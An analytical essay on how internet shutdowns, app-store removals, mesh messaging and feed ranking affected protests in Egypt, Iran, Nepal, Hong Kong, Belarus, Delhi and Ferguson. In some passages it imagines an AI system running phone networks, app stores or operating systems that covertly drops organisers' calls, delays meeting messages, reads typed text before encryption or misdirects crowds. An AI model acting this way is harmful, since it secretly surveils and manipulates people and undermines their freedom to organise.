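*The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'* (Gerbaudo, 2013) gives estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 people in Cairo's Tahrir Square on 25 January, the first day of protest, and more than 200,000 in the city centre on the 28th. Protests had stayed in and around Tahrir Square until the internet was cut, but on the 28th there were eight in different parts of Cairo, according to *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* (Hassanpour, 2017). By 6 pm that day, protesters had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army.

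Hassanpour thinks the cut helped cause this. When he first made the argument in 2011, Gizmodo quoted his view that the loss of phones and internet drew in people who had been unaware of the unrest or uninterested in it, and forced people to talk face to face. People who had been following the news from home now had to go out to learn anything, and they met neighbours doing the same. Crowds could form in their own streets without anyone having to reach Tahrir Square.

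His theory is a version of Granovetter's in which each person looks only at the people she is connected to. Having many connections can hold her back, because most of those people are usually staying at home, and a small group is more likely to contain an unusually high share of protesters. Suppose that 10 percent of a city is protesting, and that everyone else will join once at least 30 percent of their own contacts have. If a woman follows ten randomly chosen people online, the chance that at least three of them are protesting is about 7 percent. If the internet cut leaves her with only three neighbours to look at, she needs just one of them to be protesting, and the chance of at least one is about 27 percent.

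By the same arithmetic, a cut can also hurt a movement. If 40 percent of the city is already protesting, the chance falls from 83 percent with ten contacts to 78 percent with three. So if Hassanpour is right, a cut helps a protest most when few people have joined.

Gerbaudo interviewed 15 middle-class activists, and several described people who fit the argument. Abdallah, a football supporter, had friends who ended up in the protests while looking for brothers and sisters they could no longer phone. Another activist's cousin had mocked the idea of a revolution through Facebook but joined the demonstrations once the government shut down communications.

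The cut also contradicted the official news. On 26 January the state newspaper *al-Ahram* had reported that the people in Tahrir Square were there to congratulate the police. A student told Gerbaudo it angered people that state television denied there were any protests while the government was switching off their phones.

### What else happened that Friday

28 January was a Friday, and organisers had called for protests after the noon prayers. People all over Cairo would be gathered at their local mosques then, so crowds would have formed in many places with or without the internet. Some activists had set meeting points on Facebook well in advance. MERIP's *Revolution and Counter Revolution in the Egyptian Media* (2011) reports that instructions for the day had circulated by e-mail and on paper before the cut. The Muslim Brotherhood, a large Islamist organisation, also supported the protest.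 Hassanpour's comparison of the 28th with Tuesday the 25th can't separate the effect of the cut from the effect of the prayers.

The police left the streets that evening, which made it much safer to go out. This may explain some of the growth in the crowds over the following days, but not how the crowds had defeated the police.

Only about 24 percent of Egyptian households had internet access, so losing mobile phones probably affected more people than losing the internet did. Gerbaudo found his interviewees through other activists, so he was unlikely to meet anyone who had stayed at home because they had no news about where to go. He also accepts that the movement no longer needed the internet by the time it was cut. One organiser told him that the work had been 80 percent Facebook and 20 percent face to face before 25 January, and the reverse afterwards.

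Huge crowds also came to Tahrir Square the following Friday, when the internet was working again. The cut failed to stop a protest that people had already planned. It plausibly made the protest larger, but the evidence for this comes from a single day on which several other things changed.

### How Iran blocked traffic but kept its routes

Protests over the collapse of Iran's currency began on 28 December 2025. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) combines public measurements with users' reports to reconstruct what happened to the internet. The table also draws on a technical report from Filterwatch, a project of the US-based human rights organisation Miaan Group.

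| Date | State of the network |
|---|---|
| 29 December to 7 January | Local cuts and severe slowdowns in Tehran and other cities |
| 8 January | National cut, beginning at 8 pm |
| 15 to 17 January | Text messages return, followed by domestic apps |
| 18 January | Google Search works again, but most foreign services don't |
| 27 January | Connections return more widely, but only to approved services |
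| 28 February | Second national cut, as US and Israeli airstrikes begin |

To send data to a network, the rest of the internet needs a route to it. Each network announces its addresses to neighbouring networks, which pass the announcement on until routers everywhere know where to send traffic for those addresses. Egypt withdrew its announcements in 2011, which made the country unreachable. Iran had used the same method for much of its 2019 shutdown, but in 2026 it kept most of its routes and blocked the traffic itself:

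1. In the afternoon of 8 January the state telecom company, which carries most of Iran's foreign traffic, began withdrawing routes for addresses in the newer format, IPv6.
2. At 8 pm traffic in the older and more common format, IPv4, began to fall. It took more than two hours to reach almost nothing.
3. Iran went on announcing about 98 percent of its IPv4 addresses. Data still found its way to the Iranian network, where filters at the edge stopped it.
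4. The filters could then make exceptions for approved people and services.

Iran's filters can do the third step in several ways. When a phone looks up a banned website's address, a filter can return a false one. If the phone already has the right address, the filter can read the site's name in the first part of the connection and inject a signal that ends it. Aceto and colleagues warn that studies of these methods predate the January shutdown and may not describe it exactly. But *Iran’s Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) found similar interference in June 2025, during the war with Israel, and traced it to a centralised gateway at the border.

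Measurements from abroad can show which method a government is using. Georgia Tech's *Iran’s Latest Internet Blackout Extends to Phones and Starlink* (2026) describes how the university's researchers track route announcements and send test signals to devices in millions of networks, most of which reply automatically. In January the replies from Iran fell to about 3 percent while the announcements barely changed. If Iran had withdrawn its routes, both would have fallen.

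*From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) explains that a government would keep its IPv4 routes so that it could give chosen users full access while everyone else had none. Filterwatch believes the government withdrew the IPv6 routes to push people onto IPv4, which its filters could monitor more easily. This is less convincing because, by Madory's figures, IPv6 normally carried under 1 percent of the traffic entering Iran.

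The government also cut communication inside the country. Iran had spent more than a decade building the National Information Network, a domestic internet that could keep banks and local apps running without a connection to the outside world. Filterwatch reports that the authorities shut down this network on 8 January, along with text messages, mobile phones and landlines, though landline calls sometimes worked. Filterwatch also cites reports that the economy was losing about 5 trillion tomans a day.

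The shutdown let the government reward people with internet access for saying what it wanted. State-aligned news agencies kept posting on Telegram and X throughout the shutdown. A Telegram channel linked to the office of Hassan Khomeini, a grandson of the revolution's leader, came back on 13 January, the same day he publicly condemned the protests.

It also made the next shutdown easier to sustain. The cut that began on 28 February had lasted more than 48 days when Madory (2026) described it in *Iran's Internet Blackout*. Far more traffic was getting in than during the January cut, because the government had approved more users, and phone companies were selling "Pro Internet" SIM cards to a limited group. Madory suggests that such exceptions reduce the pressure on a government to reconnect everyone else. Businesses that might have demanded the internet back can ask for an exception instead.

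### Getting messages through

Satellite internet avoids the national gateway because a terminal connects directly to a satellite. By January 2026 activists had smuggled about 50,000 terminals for Starlink, the service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, into Iran, which has some 90 million people. Starlink made the service free there during the shutdown. The government jammed the signals, and up to 80 percent of the data was lost in some areas, but the connection worked fairly well elsewhere. Owning a terminal was a crime, and officials searched Tehran for them.

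Filterwatch says that shared terminals connected thousands of people. One person with a terminal could also send out a video for a whole neighbourhood, so the terminals did more to get news out of the country than you would expect from the number of users. But they connected far too few people to replace the ordinary internet for organising a march.

Most virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide what a user is connecting to, failed completely. They disguise banned traffic, which is little help when the filter blocks everything that has not been approved. Filterwatch collected reports that a few proxies worked, and that people were sharing their settings in the comments under articles on state-sanctioned news sites. Some Iranians also downloaded apps that pass messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth.

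Filterwatch makes a much larger claim for a messaging app that ran on domestic infrastructure, saying it served hundreds of thousands of people, and potentially millions. Volunteers set up servers for it and installed it on their neighbours' phones. The same report says both that the authorities had shut down the domestic network and that domestic infrastructure stayed operational. Perhaps parts of the network survived, or the app became useful only after domestic services began to return in mid-January. Filterwatch doesn't explain how it counted users, and it recommends more support for such tools, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

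### The killing and the blackout

CFR's *Iran's Protests and the Internet Blackout That Followed* cites a count of at least 2,615 people killed by 15 January, from the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA). The dead included 2,435 protesters and 153 members of the security forces, and HRANA was still investigating 882 other reported deaths. The Iranian government later announced a total of 3,117 deaths and described hundreds of the dead as terrorists. HRANA's count passed 7,000 in February. According to two senior officials in Iran's health ministry cited by *Time* magazine, as many as 30,000 people could have died on 8 and 9 January alone.

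HRANA's figures are minimums that rise as it checks more cases. The government had an obvious reason to report a low number, and the highest estimate relies on unnamed officials. The blackout made all these figures harder to check. *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026) points out that it also helped officials dismiss real footage as fake.

Iran's protests ended within days of the internet cut, but it is unclear whether the cut ended them, because the worst killing began the same night. People who stayed at home on 12 January may have done so because they could not learn where others were meeting, or because they had seen someone shot. The cut was national, so no city had shootings but kept the internet, and researchers can't separate the two effects by comparing cities.

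The two also affected each other. Security forces who expect no video to get out may be readier to shoot, and survivors who can't phone their friends may underestimate the danger or imagine something worse. Most evidence about crowds comes from videos and messages, so a shutdown reduces the number of protests that outsiders know about even if just as many take place. CFR cites news reports that the blackout provoked people and that gatherings increased after 9 January. Georgia Tech's researchers date the end of the protests to 13 January. Nobody has turnout figures good enough to show what happened between those dates.

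As in Cairo, the internet cut came too late to stop people planning the first night. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last Shah, had asked Iranians to start chanting at 8 pm on 8 and 9 January, and internet traffic began to fall at 8 pm on the 8th. Anyone who had heard the appeal already knew when to go out. After those two nights, people needed a new time and place, and with the internet cut they were much less likely to agree on them.

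### Shutdowns elsewhere

Authorities imposed a record 304 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, according to figures cited in *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026), and 2025 broke that record. A few hours without mobile data in one district counts the same as a national blackout, so these figures are better evidence of how common shutdowns have become than of how many people they affect.

*Pulling the Plug* (2015), by the political scientist Anita Gohdes, compares daily records of killings in Syria with national internet outages. The government killed more people during the outages, and Gohdes concluded that it used the outages as part of its military operations. If that pattern is common, the effects of blackouts will be hard to separate from those of violence in many countries besides Iran.

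*Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (2020), by Jan Rydzak, Moses Karanja and Nicholas Opiyo, found that internet shutdowns in African countries did not reliably stop protest. In an earlier study of India, Rydzak found that protests under a shutdown became more violent from day to day than protests elsewhere, while the effect on peaceful demonstrations was unclear. His explanation is that a peaceful march takes more coordination than a riot. If he is right, shutdowns would hurt a movement that depends on ordinary people feeling safe enough to join.

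All these comparisons are hard to interpret because governments cut the internet when they expect trouble. Protest might well be more frequent or more violent during shutdowns even if the shutdowns reduced it.

Researchers can get around this by using lightning, which damages phone equipment and slows the spread of mobile coverage for reasons unrelated to politics. Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei did this for Africa in *Liberation Technology* (2020), and found that mobile coverage increased protest when the economy got worse. Economists have since used both lightning and damage to undersea cables to study the Arab world, and estimate that access to independent media, mainly through the internet, raises a person's chance of protesting by about 4 percentage points, or 28 percent of the average.

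These studies measure the effects of having access for months or years, during which people can make contacts and learn about their government. Cutting access afterward might not undo those contacts or that knowledge. Both findings are therefore compatible with Hassanpour's argument, but neither supports it.

### Nepal: a ban that everyone noticed

On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government ordered internet providers to block 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp, because the companies had not registered with it. Young Nepalis had recently been sharing posts about the luxurious lives of politicians' children. On 8 September thousands of them protested in Kathmandu against corruption and the ban. Police killed at least 19 people that day, and the government lifted the ban that night. The next day crowds set fire to the parliament building and Prime Minister K. P.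 Sharma Oli resigned.

The anger about corruption was older than the ban, and the shootings probably did more than the ban to bring Oli down. But the ban gave people who were already angry a new grievance and made it common knowledge. Anyone who lost Facebook and WhatsApp knew that nearly everyone she knew had lost them too, and that they knew it as well. The posts about politicians' children couldn't do this, because a person who saw one didn't know how many others had seen it.

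Nepal's ban had also left people able to organise, because phones still worked and so did TikTok, which had registered. This shows the risk of announcing a ban while leaving people able to respond to it. Egypt's shutdown sent a similar signal to everyone who woke up on 28 January without a working phone, and Gerbaudo argues that it made the government look afraid of ordinary people organising themselves.

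### Slowdowns that look like faults

For the first ten days of the protests, Iran's authorities mostly avoided sending that signal. In parts of Tehran such as the Grand Bazaar and the university district, phones appeared online but apps wouldn't load. Filterwatch calls these "zombie connections". A VPN could show as connected but carry no data, and people a few streets away often had no trouble. Affected users couldn't easily tell whether the problem was the government, their phone company or their phone.

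These disruptions were too local to appear in national traffic statistics, but Aceto and colleagues later found a possible trace of them. On 4 January, web traffic that appeared to come from people fell to about 35 percent of its peak, while the share from automated programs rose. Unreliable connections could explain this, since people give up on a page that won't load but programs keep trying. A public holiday on 2 January may also have contributed. At the time, the best evidence came from users who told Filterwatch what was happening on their phones.

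There is no good estimate of how much these slowdowns reduced protest. They didn't stop it, since protests spread to many more cities during those ten days and the government then turned to an obvious cut. By interfering covertly, the government avoided the public reaction that Nepal's ban produced, but it left people with much of their ability to communicate.

An AI system that ran the phone networks might face less of a trade-off. Iran's authorities slowed whole districts, which disrupted everyone there and gave neighbours the same fault to complain about. A system that could follow individual conversations could drop one call between two organisers, or deliver a message about a meeting an hour after it began. Everybody else's phone would work normally, so the rest of the city would have no reason to go outside to find out what was wrong. The two organisers could discover the problem by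 meeting and comparing the messages they had sent and received, but a single late message would give them little reason to check.

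## Hong Kong, Belarus and Delhi: AirDrop, Telegram channels and mesh apps

Protesters can't control the phone network, but they can choose which apps to use. In Hong Kong in 2019 and Belarus in 2020, many organised through Telegram, a messaging service that runs over the internet. In Delhi in July 2026, the authorities cut mobile internet around a protest site, and many people tried Bitchat, which can pass messages directly between nearby phones. Organisers could use Telegram to tell people at home where to go, but it needed a working connection and administrators, whom the police could arrest. Bitchat needed neither, but it worked best where many users stood close together, and Apple and Google could make it hard to get.

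### Hong Kong: groups, votes and leaflets

In June 2019 crowds in Hong Kong marched against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. Organisers claimed that almost two million people joined the march on 16 June, while the police estimated 338,000. Albrecht and Jensen (2021), in *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests*, interviewed 11 participants in that year's protests. The interviewees favoured Telegram, where they belonged to small private groups and large public ones. The protests were supposed to be leaderless, but the groups' administrators had in effect become leaders.

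On 11 June the police arrested Ivan Ip, the administrator of a Telegram group with more than 20,000 members, at his home.

An arrest endangered the rest of a group, because the police might read its messages on the seized phone. Cryptographers call a system forward secret if someone who steals its keys today still can't read yesterday's messages. They call it post-compromise secure if the conversation can become safe again after a theft. Albrecht and Jensen found that protesters achieved forms of both by their own actions when they believed a member had been arrested. In a chat group, deleting old messages keeps the police from reading them, and removing the arrested member keeps new messages off the seized phone. Both depend on somebody noticing the arrest before the police unlock the phone.

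The interviewees also relied on Telegram's security, which was weaker than many users supposed. Telegram doesn't encrypt group chats end to end, so the company could read them. Accounts are also tied to phone numbers, and in August 2019 local engineers warned that anyone who saved a long list of numbers as contacts could match some of them to the pseudonyms in a public group. Telegram then added a setting to prevent this. Eleven interviews can't show how many protesters took such precautions, or how many the police identified anyway.

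Proposals for what to do next often came from LIHKG, a local forum where users vote posts up or down. Everyone on the forum could see the vote totals, so a person who read a popular plan for Saturday also learned that thousands of others had read and liked it. This comes much closer to common knowledge than a private message does. Users needed an email address from a Hong Kong internet provider or university to register, which made it harder for outsiders to skew the votes.

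Telegram groups also held quick polls. The BBC reported that about 4,000 people voted on the evening of 21 June on whether a crowd should stay outside police headquarters, and that only 39 percent wanted to go home. But people at home and police officers could also vote.

Hong Kong protesters used AirDrop, which finds nearby Apple devices by Bluetooth and sends them files over Wi-Fi, to reach people who hadn't joined any group or channel. They sent leaflets in simplified Chinese characters to visitors from the mainland, whose apps censored news of the protests. If a visitor's phone accepted files from everyone, the leaflet appeared on the screen without the visitor looking for it. This got around what Roberts calls friction, which works mainly on people who won't go looking for censored information.

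In November 2022 Apple changed the software on iPhones sold in mainland China so that AirDrop's "everyone" setting switched itself off after ten minutes. It later made the same change worldwide and said this was to prevent unwanted files. Friends could still use AirDrop to share a leaflet, but a stranger on a train would now rarely have the setting on. AirDrop also did not protect senders' identities well. In January 2024 Beijing's justice bureau announced that a local institute had extracted senders' phone numbers and email addresses from phones that received files, and that this had helped the police identify suspects.

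### Belarus: two million subscribers to one channel

On 9 August 2020 Belarusian officials announced that Alexander Lukashenko, president since 1994, had won about 80 percent of the vote. Many Belarusians believed the count was fraudulent and protested that night. The government cut most internet access for about three days, but some people could still open Telegram through proxies, servers that relay traffic to get around blocked connections.

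The most influential Telegram channel was NEXTA Live, which Stsiapan Putsila, a Belarusian in his early twenties, ran from Warsaw with a few colleagues. Only a channel's owners can post in it, unlike a group, where members can talk to one another. NEXTA Live soon had more than two million subscribers, though some lived outside Belarus, which had about 9.5 million people.

The channel published times, meeting points and routes, along with videos that people in Belarus sent in. Everyone who followed it received the same instructions, and Telegram showed the number of views under each post. A woman in Minsk could therefore guess that her neighbours knew the plan for Sunday and expected her to know it too. Some estimates put the crowd in Minsk on Sunday 16 August at 200,000 or more.

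It is hard to judge how much of this the channel caused. Police had detained nearly 7,000 people in the first days and beaten many of them, which angered Belarusians who had never protested. Protesting on Sunday afternoons also became a habit, as it had on Monday evenings in Leipzig, so after a few weeks people would probably have come out without a post to remind them.

The police could read the plan as easily as the protesters could. On Sundays the authorities closed metro stations and cut mobile internet in central Minsk, and officers waited along the route. Police detained more than 1,000 people across the country on 8 November alone. Later that month the opposition replaced the single central march with many smaller ones in residential districts. These were harder to block, but marchers could no longer see the whole crowd. Onlookers would also have learned less from a small local march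 about how many people still opposed Lukashenko.

Security officers joined some neighbourhood chat groups under false names and took over the accounts of administrators they had arrested, which let them see who belonged. Subscribers to a channel can't see one another, so an infiltrator learns much less by joining one. After a court declared NEXTA's material extremist in October 2020, police could use traces of the channel found on a person's phone against them.

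On 23 May 2021 the Belarusian authorities used a false bomb threat to force a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius to land in Minsk as it crossed Belarus, and arrested Raman Pratasevich, NEXTA's former editor-in-chief. He later praised Lukashenko on state television. The large marches had ended months earlier, so his arrest can't explain why they stopped, but it does show how important the government thought a few editors were. Anyone who had taken over the channel's account in August 2020 could have sent much of the crowd to the wrong square, and a system that ran Telegram itself could have done so without taking over the account.

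### Delhi: a surge in downloads

The Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), a youth movement, brought tens of thousands of people onto the streets of Delhi in July 2026. They were angry about leaked exam papers and wanted the education minister to resign. On 20 July they marched towards Parliament. The authorities suspended mobile internet around Parliament and the nearby protest site, Jantar Mantar, and disrupted the Delhi Metro, according to the Lowy Institute's *Cockroach Janata Party*.

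CNA's *Preparing for disruption* reports that weekly downloads of Bitchat in India rose more than eightfold. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, had launched the app a year earlier. Downloads of two similar apps, Bridgefy and Briar, rose by 193 and 57 percent. India had accounted for about 1 percent of Bitchat's downloads worldwide over the previous 30 days, but its share was about 85 percent between 17 and 23 July, by the market-research figures in Business Standard's *What is Bitchat, Jack Dorsey's messaging app removed from app stores?*

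Bitchat passed 250,000 daily users on 22 July, its highest figure so far. Some of those users may have been outside India, and the app also has a mode that uses the internet, so the figure doesn't show how many sent a message by Bluetooth at a protest. Nigam Mishra, a 22-year-old software entrepreneur, told CNA that the app couldn't match WhatsApp but was useful when friends got separated in the crowd. He had heard of it from ChatGPT and recommended it to other protesters in an Instagram video. People therefore learned about an app that works without the internet through two large online services, either of which could have left it out.

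### How a message crosses a crowd

Bitchat, Bridgefy and Briar can all connect phones without towers or servers. In Bitchat and Bridgefy, the phones form a mesh network, in which each one passes on messages for others. Suppose Asha, at one end of a square, types a warning that police have closed the north gate. Her phone gives the message an identifying number and a limit on how many times other phones may pass it on, then sends it to phones within Bluetooth range. A phone that has already received a message with that number ignores it. Any other phone displays the warning, lowers the limit by one and sends the message on to its own neighbours. Without the number, phones would keep passing the same warning back and forth. A private message travels the same way but is encrypted, so the people whose phones relay it can't read it.

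Bluetooth usually reaches 30 to 100 metres, according to The Tribune's *Bitchat & the challenge of Internet-free messaging*. Bitchat's published design allows a message seven hops between phones. At 30 metres a hop, it could travel at most 210 metres before the phones dropped it, which is enough to cover a large square but not a city.

A message can make those hops only if there are enough phones. Mathematicians who study randomly scattered points have found that a network connects over long distances once each point has about 4.5 others in range. Below that number it breaks into small separate clusters. If there are d users per square metre and the range is r metres, each phone has on average

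d × π × r²

others in range. With a range of 30 metres, this reaches 4.5 when there are about 0.0016 users per square metre, or 1,600 per square kilometre. The table applies this to a city and a crowd in which 1 percent of people have the app. The figures are the author's arithmetic and do not come from a published study.

| | People per km² | Users per km² | Other users within 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
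| City | 10,000 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Crowd with one person per square metre | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 28 |
| Needed for a connected network | | 1,600 | 4.5 |

In the city, most users have nobody in range, and about 16 percent of the population would need the app for the network to connect, compared with 0.16 percent of the crowd. Even if all 250,000 of Bitchat's users on 22 July had been in Delhi, spread evenly over its roughly 1,480 square kilometres, there would have been only about 170 per square kilometre.

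These numbers are rough. If phones can reach each other across 100 metres with nothing in the way, a network needs only about 140 users per square kilometre, a density those 250,000 people could only just have reached. But walls and bodies weaken Bluetooth signals, and city residents are indoors most of the time. They also cluster in blocks of flats instead of being spread out at random, which helps neighbours reach each other but leaves gaps between blocks. Someone who walks from one cluster to another can carry a stored message across the gap, though it may arrive hours late. In a very dense crowd, thousands of phones repeating every message could jam one another's signals.

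The main difference between the two rows still holds. A mesh can help an existing crowd spread a warning or agree on which way to walk. It is much worse for telling scattered people at home that a crowd is going to form, which they need to know before deciding whether to come. Srinivas Kodali, a technology policy researcher, made a similar point about Delhi, telling CNA that such apps work well where people are densely packed but are of limited use during a shutdown.

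### What security reviewers found

Hong Kong's protesters downloaded Bridgefy in 2019 in case the government cut the internet. Cryptographers at Royal Holloway, University of London, reported in 2020 that an attacker could track its users, read their private messages, pretend to be someone else, and shut down the network with a single specially made message. Bridgefy adopted the encryption used by Signal, a well-regarded messaging app, but a second review in 2022 found that attackers could still read some private messages.

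Dorsey released Bitchat in July 2025 without an outside security review, and soon added a warning about this. Within days the researcher Alex Radocea showed that an attacker could impersonate a user's trusted contact. Bitchat's developers later changed how the app encrypts messages.

Developers can repair faults like these, but they can do little about a police officer who installs the app, stands in the square and reads public posts, or who posts a false warning to make a crowd run. Encryption also doesn't hide a phone's Bluetooth signals, which someone nearby with a receiver may be able to use to find the phone.

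### When Bitchat left the stores in India

Late on 23 July 2026 the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, part of the home ministry, gave Google, Apple and GitHub three hours to act against the apps. According to The Tech Trace's *The Indian govt's crackdown on Bluetooth-enabled messaging apps that wasn't?*, the centre told Google to remove Bitchat, Briar and Bridgefy, and Apple to remove Bitchat and Bridgefy, since Briar has no iPhone version. It told GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, to take down three pages of Bitchat's code and releases. The government objected that investigators couldn't intercept messages or get users' details from a company, and that the apps let people get around internet shutdowns.

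The companies removed nothing. The Tech Trace found all three apps in Google's store on 24, 26 and 27 July, and Bitchat and Bridgefy in Apple's. Outlook Business found all three still in Google's store on 29 July. GitHub explained that it first gives the owner of the code a chance to appeal. An unnamed technology executive told The Tech Trace that on 24 July the government had told companies not to take the apps down, and other outlets also reported a withdrawal. The evidence for a withdrawal comes from private conversations, but any reporter could check that the apps were still in the stores.

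Bitchat left Apple's and Google's Indian app stores in October. On 3 October Dorsey published a notice in which Apple told him it was removing the app on the orders of the technology ministry. Cadena 3's *Bitchat de Jack Dorsey se retira de las tiendas de aplicaciones* reports that the app was missing from Google's Indian store the same day, and that several Indian internet providers no longer opened its website. It was then unclear whether Google had also received an order. National Herald's *Govt blocks Bitchat, but determined users can still bypass the ban* says that both companies complied with the ministry's directions. Reports of the removal concern Bitchat, not Briar or Bridgefy.

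By then the CJP was protesting again, over changes to the voter rolls, and the authorities had cut the internet around Jantar Mantar for 12 hours on 2 October. Three days after Apple's notice, government sources said Bitchat had to be removed because anyone could use it to relay messages across several devices, according to ETV Bharat's *Bitchat's Removal From App Stores* (2026).

The two attempts used different parts of India's Information Technology Act. The July notices relied on a section under which a company that ignores an official notice can lose its legal protection for what users post. Tech Policy Press points out that this route requires no hearing for the developer. In October the ministry used Section 69A, which lets the government block information from public view. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi, argues that this covers unlawful information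 but not an entire app that works during shutdowns. In a separate case about a block on all of Telegram, the government argued for a broader reading in which "information" includes software, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. According to a Malayalam report by ETV Bharat (2026), a society in Kerala has challenged the Bitchat order, and the state's High Court has told the government, Apple and Google to respond, with a hearing set for 11 November.

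Removing the app did not end the protests. Students, farmers and opposition parties were still demonstrating in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Modi critics face growing constraints on travel, speech in India*. But most of them still had the internet most of the time, so we can learn little from this about how a movement would manage with neither the app nor the internet.

### Phones, stores and updates

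For iPhone owners in India, Apple's store is effectively the only way to install an app. Android users can also download an installation file from elsewhere, and since July Bitchat has let them send the app to a nearby phone without the internet. National Herald expects the block to burden ordinary users more than determined ones.

That matters more for a mesh app than for most software, because its usefulness depends on how many people nearby have it. Suppose a block cuts use in the crowd above from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The crowd would then have 1,000 users per square kilometre, too few for a connected network at a range of 30 metres, even with people standing shoulder to shoulder in places.

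Google is making direct installation slower as well. Since September 2026, it has required developers to register their identities for apps on phones running its certified version of Android in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and it plans to extend the system to India in 2027. Users can still install an unregistered developer's app with special tools or after a 24-hour wait. But a protester who reaches the square and finds the internet off could no longer quickly get the app from the person beside her. If Bitchat's developers register, she could avoid the wait, but Google would know who they were.

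Governments can use other control points in the same way. Apple also removed Bitchat from its store in China, where the internet regulator cited rules for services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, according to Islam's *Apple Removes Dorsey's Bitchat From China App Store Over Rules*. On 22 July India's domain registry took offline a website about the march to Parliament. The Indian Express' *Delhi HC seeks response from MeitY's NIXI on suspension of website* reports that the registry first questioned the owner's address, then objected to an unnamed keyword in the site's name, and later cited a law on national emblems. The owner moved the site to a .com domain. India has also ordered WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal to stop working on a phone once its owner removes the SIM card used to register. The government says this will reduce fraud. WhatsApp has resisted, and The Straits Times'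 *WhatsApp resists India's SIM card rule for messaging apps* (2026) reports a deadline of 31 December.

In each of these cases a government had to ask a company or registry to act, which gave GitHub time to warn Dorsey and Dorsey something to publish. An AI system that controlled the stores and the phones' operating systems would not have to send a notice. It could limit Bluetooth through a routine update, much as Apple limited AirDrop. It also wouldn't need to break encryption, since the operating system handles the text a person types before the app encrypts it. Versions of Android that don't depend on Google's services, such as LineageOS and GrapheneOS, would make this harder. But installing one takes some skill and a suitable phone, and people would have to do it before the system controlled the downloads.

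## Feed ranking and chatbot answers: who gets to see that others are protesting

A company can change how it ranks a feed without telling anyone, whereas Apple told Dorsey that it was removing Bitchat. In August 2014 protests began in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer killed Michael Brown, a Black teenager. On the evening of 13 August police faced the crowds with armoured vehicles and snipers. In *How News Flows on Social Media*, an excerpt from her 2017 book *Twitter and Tear Gas*, Tufekci recalls that posts about Ferguson dominated her Twitter feed that night. Twitter still showed posts in the order people wrote them. On Facebook, where an algorithm chose the order, she saw people pouring buckets of ice water over their heads for charity. When she tried to switch to a chronological feed, she found that some of her Facebook friends were posting about Ferguson too.

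The New Atlantis' *Net neutrality not an issue for you?* quotes Tufekci writing at the time that by the next morning Ferguson dominated her Facebook feed as well, and that many of the posts seemed to date from the night before. So Facebook did show her the news, but some hours late. A delay like that can still matter, because a crowd that is out at night may have gone home by morning. Many other people reported the same experience, and an internal Facebook document released in 2016 showed that posts about Ferguson had trailed far behind posts about the ice bucket challenge. Tufekci wonders whether the protests would have become national news without Twitter. They might have, because police arrested two reporters from national news outlets in Ferguson that same evening.

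### How a ranking hides a topic

A feed usually has far more posts to show than anyone will read. For each post, the system predicts how likely the reader is to like it, comment on it, linger over it and so on. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest scores first:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each p is a predicted chance, and each w is a weight the company chooses. In the weights Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like.

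As an invented example, suppose a like has a weight of 1 and the company lowers the weight for lingering over a post from 0.6 to 0.5.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of lingering | Score at 0.6 | Score at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity video | 20% | 40% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Protest report | 4% | 70% | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The protest report initially ranks above the video but ends up below it. If a few hundred other posts score about as well as the video, the report ranks below those too, and someone who stops after 100 posts never sees it. Yet no rule mentions protest, and anyone who searches for the report will find it.

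A small drop can then grow, because fewer people see the report, fewer react to it, and the system ranks it lower still. Tufekci calls this an "algorithmic spiral of silence". In 2014 Facebook's main signal was the Like button, which was awkward to press on a story about a teenager's death. The company later began to count how long people looked at a post and added reactions such as "sad" and "angry".

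People may mistake the effects of feed ranking for other people's indifference. When Tufekci asked 20 of her students how Facebook decided what to show them first, only two knew that it used an algorithm. The others assumed that their friends were ignoring them if nobody reacted to a post. Someone who draws that conclusion about a post against the government will expect less support for the opposition and may keep quiet next time.

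### What the ranking experiments measured

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics experiment with its feeds during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one experiment that gave some participants a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. It had about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Those given the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they also saw 15 percent more political content, but after three months their political attitudes and knowledge had not changed significantly.

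A companion experiment, more relevant to protest, removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This cut the political news in their feeds by more than half, according to the team's press release in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*. Participants then knew less about the news, though their attitudes did not measurably change. A ranking change could therefore keep people who already dislike a government from learning that a protest has begun, even without changing their attitudes.

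In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reranked feeds on X without the company's help. In the summer of 2024, their 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that sent each feed to a server before displaying it. A language model there scored political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes far down one group's feeds and added more such posts to another group's. After a week, people who had seen fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a 100-degree scale, than a control group. Those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than their own control group. Both differences were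 only just statistically significant.

The method cut people's exposure to the chosen posts by 91 percent and delayed the feed by about three seconds when they first opened it. The model classified posts by meaning and didn't need a list of banned words, so similar software could push down reports of a protest however people worded them. About 74 percent of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. That figure includes the control groups, whose feeds the researchers had not reranked, so it is weak evidence of how many people would notice.

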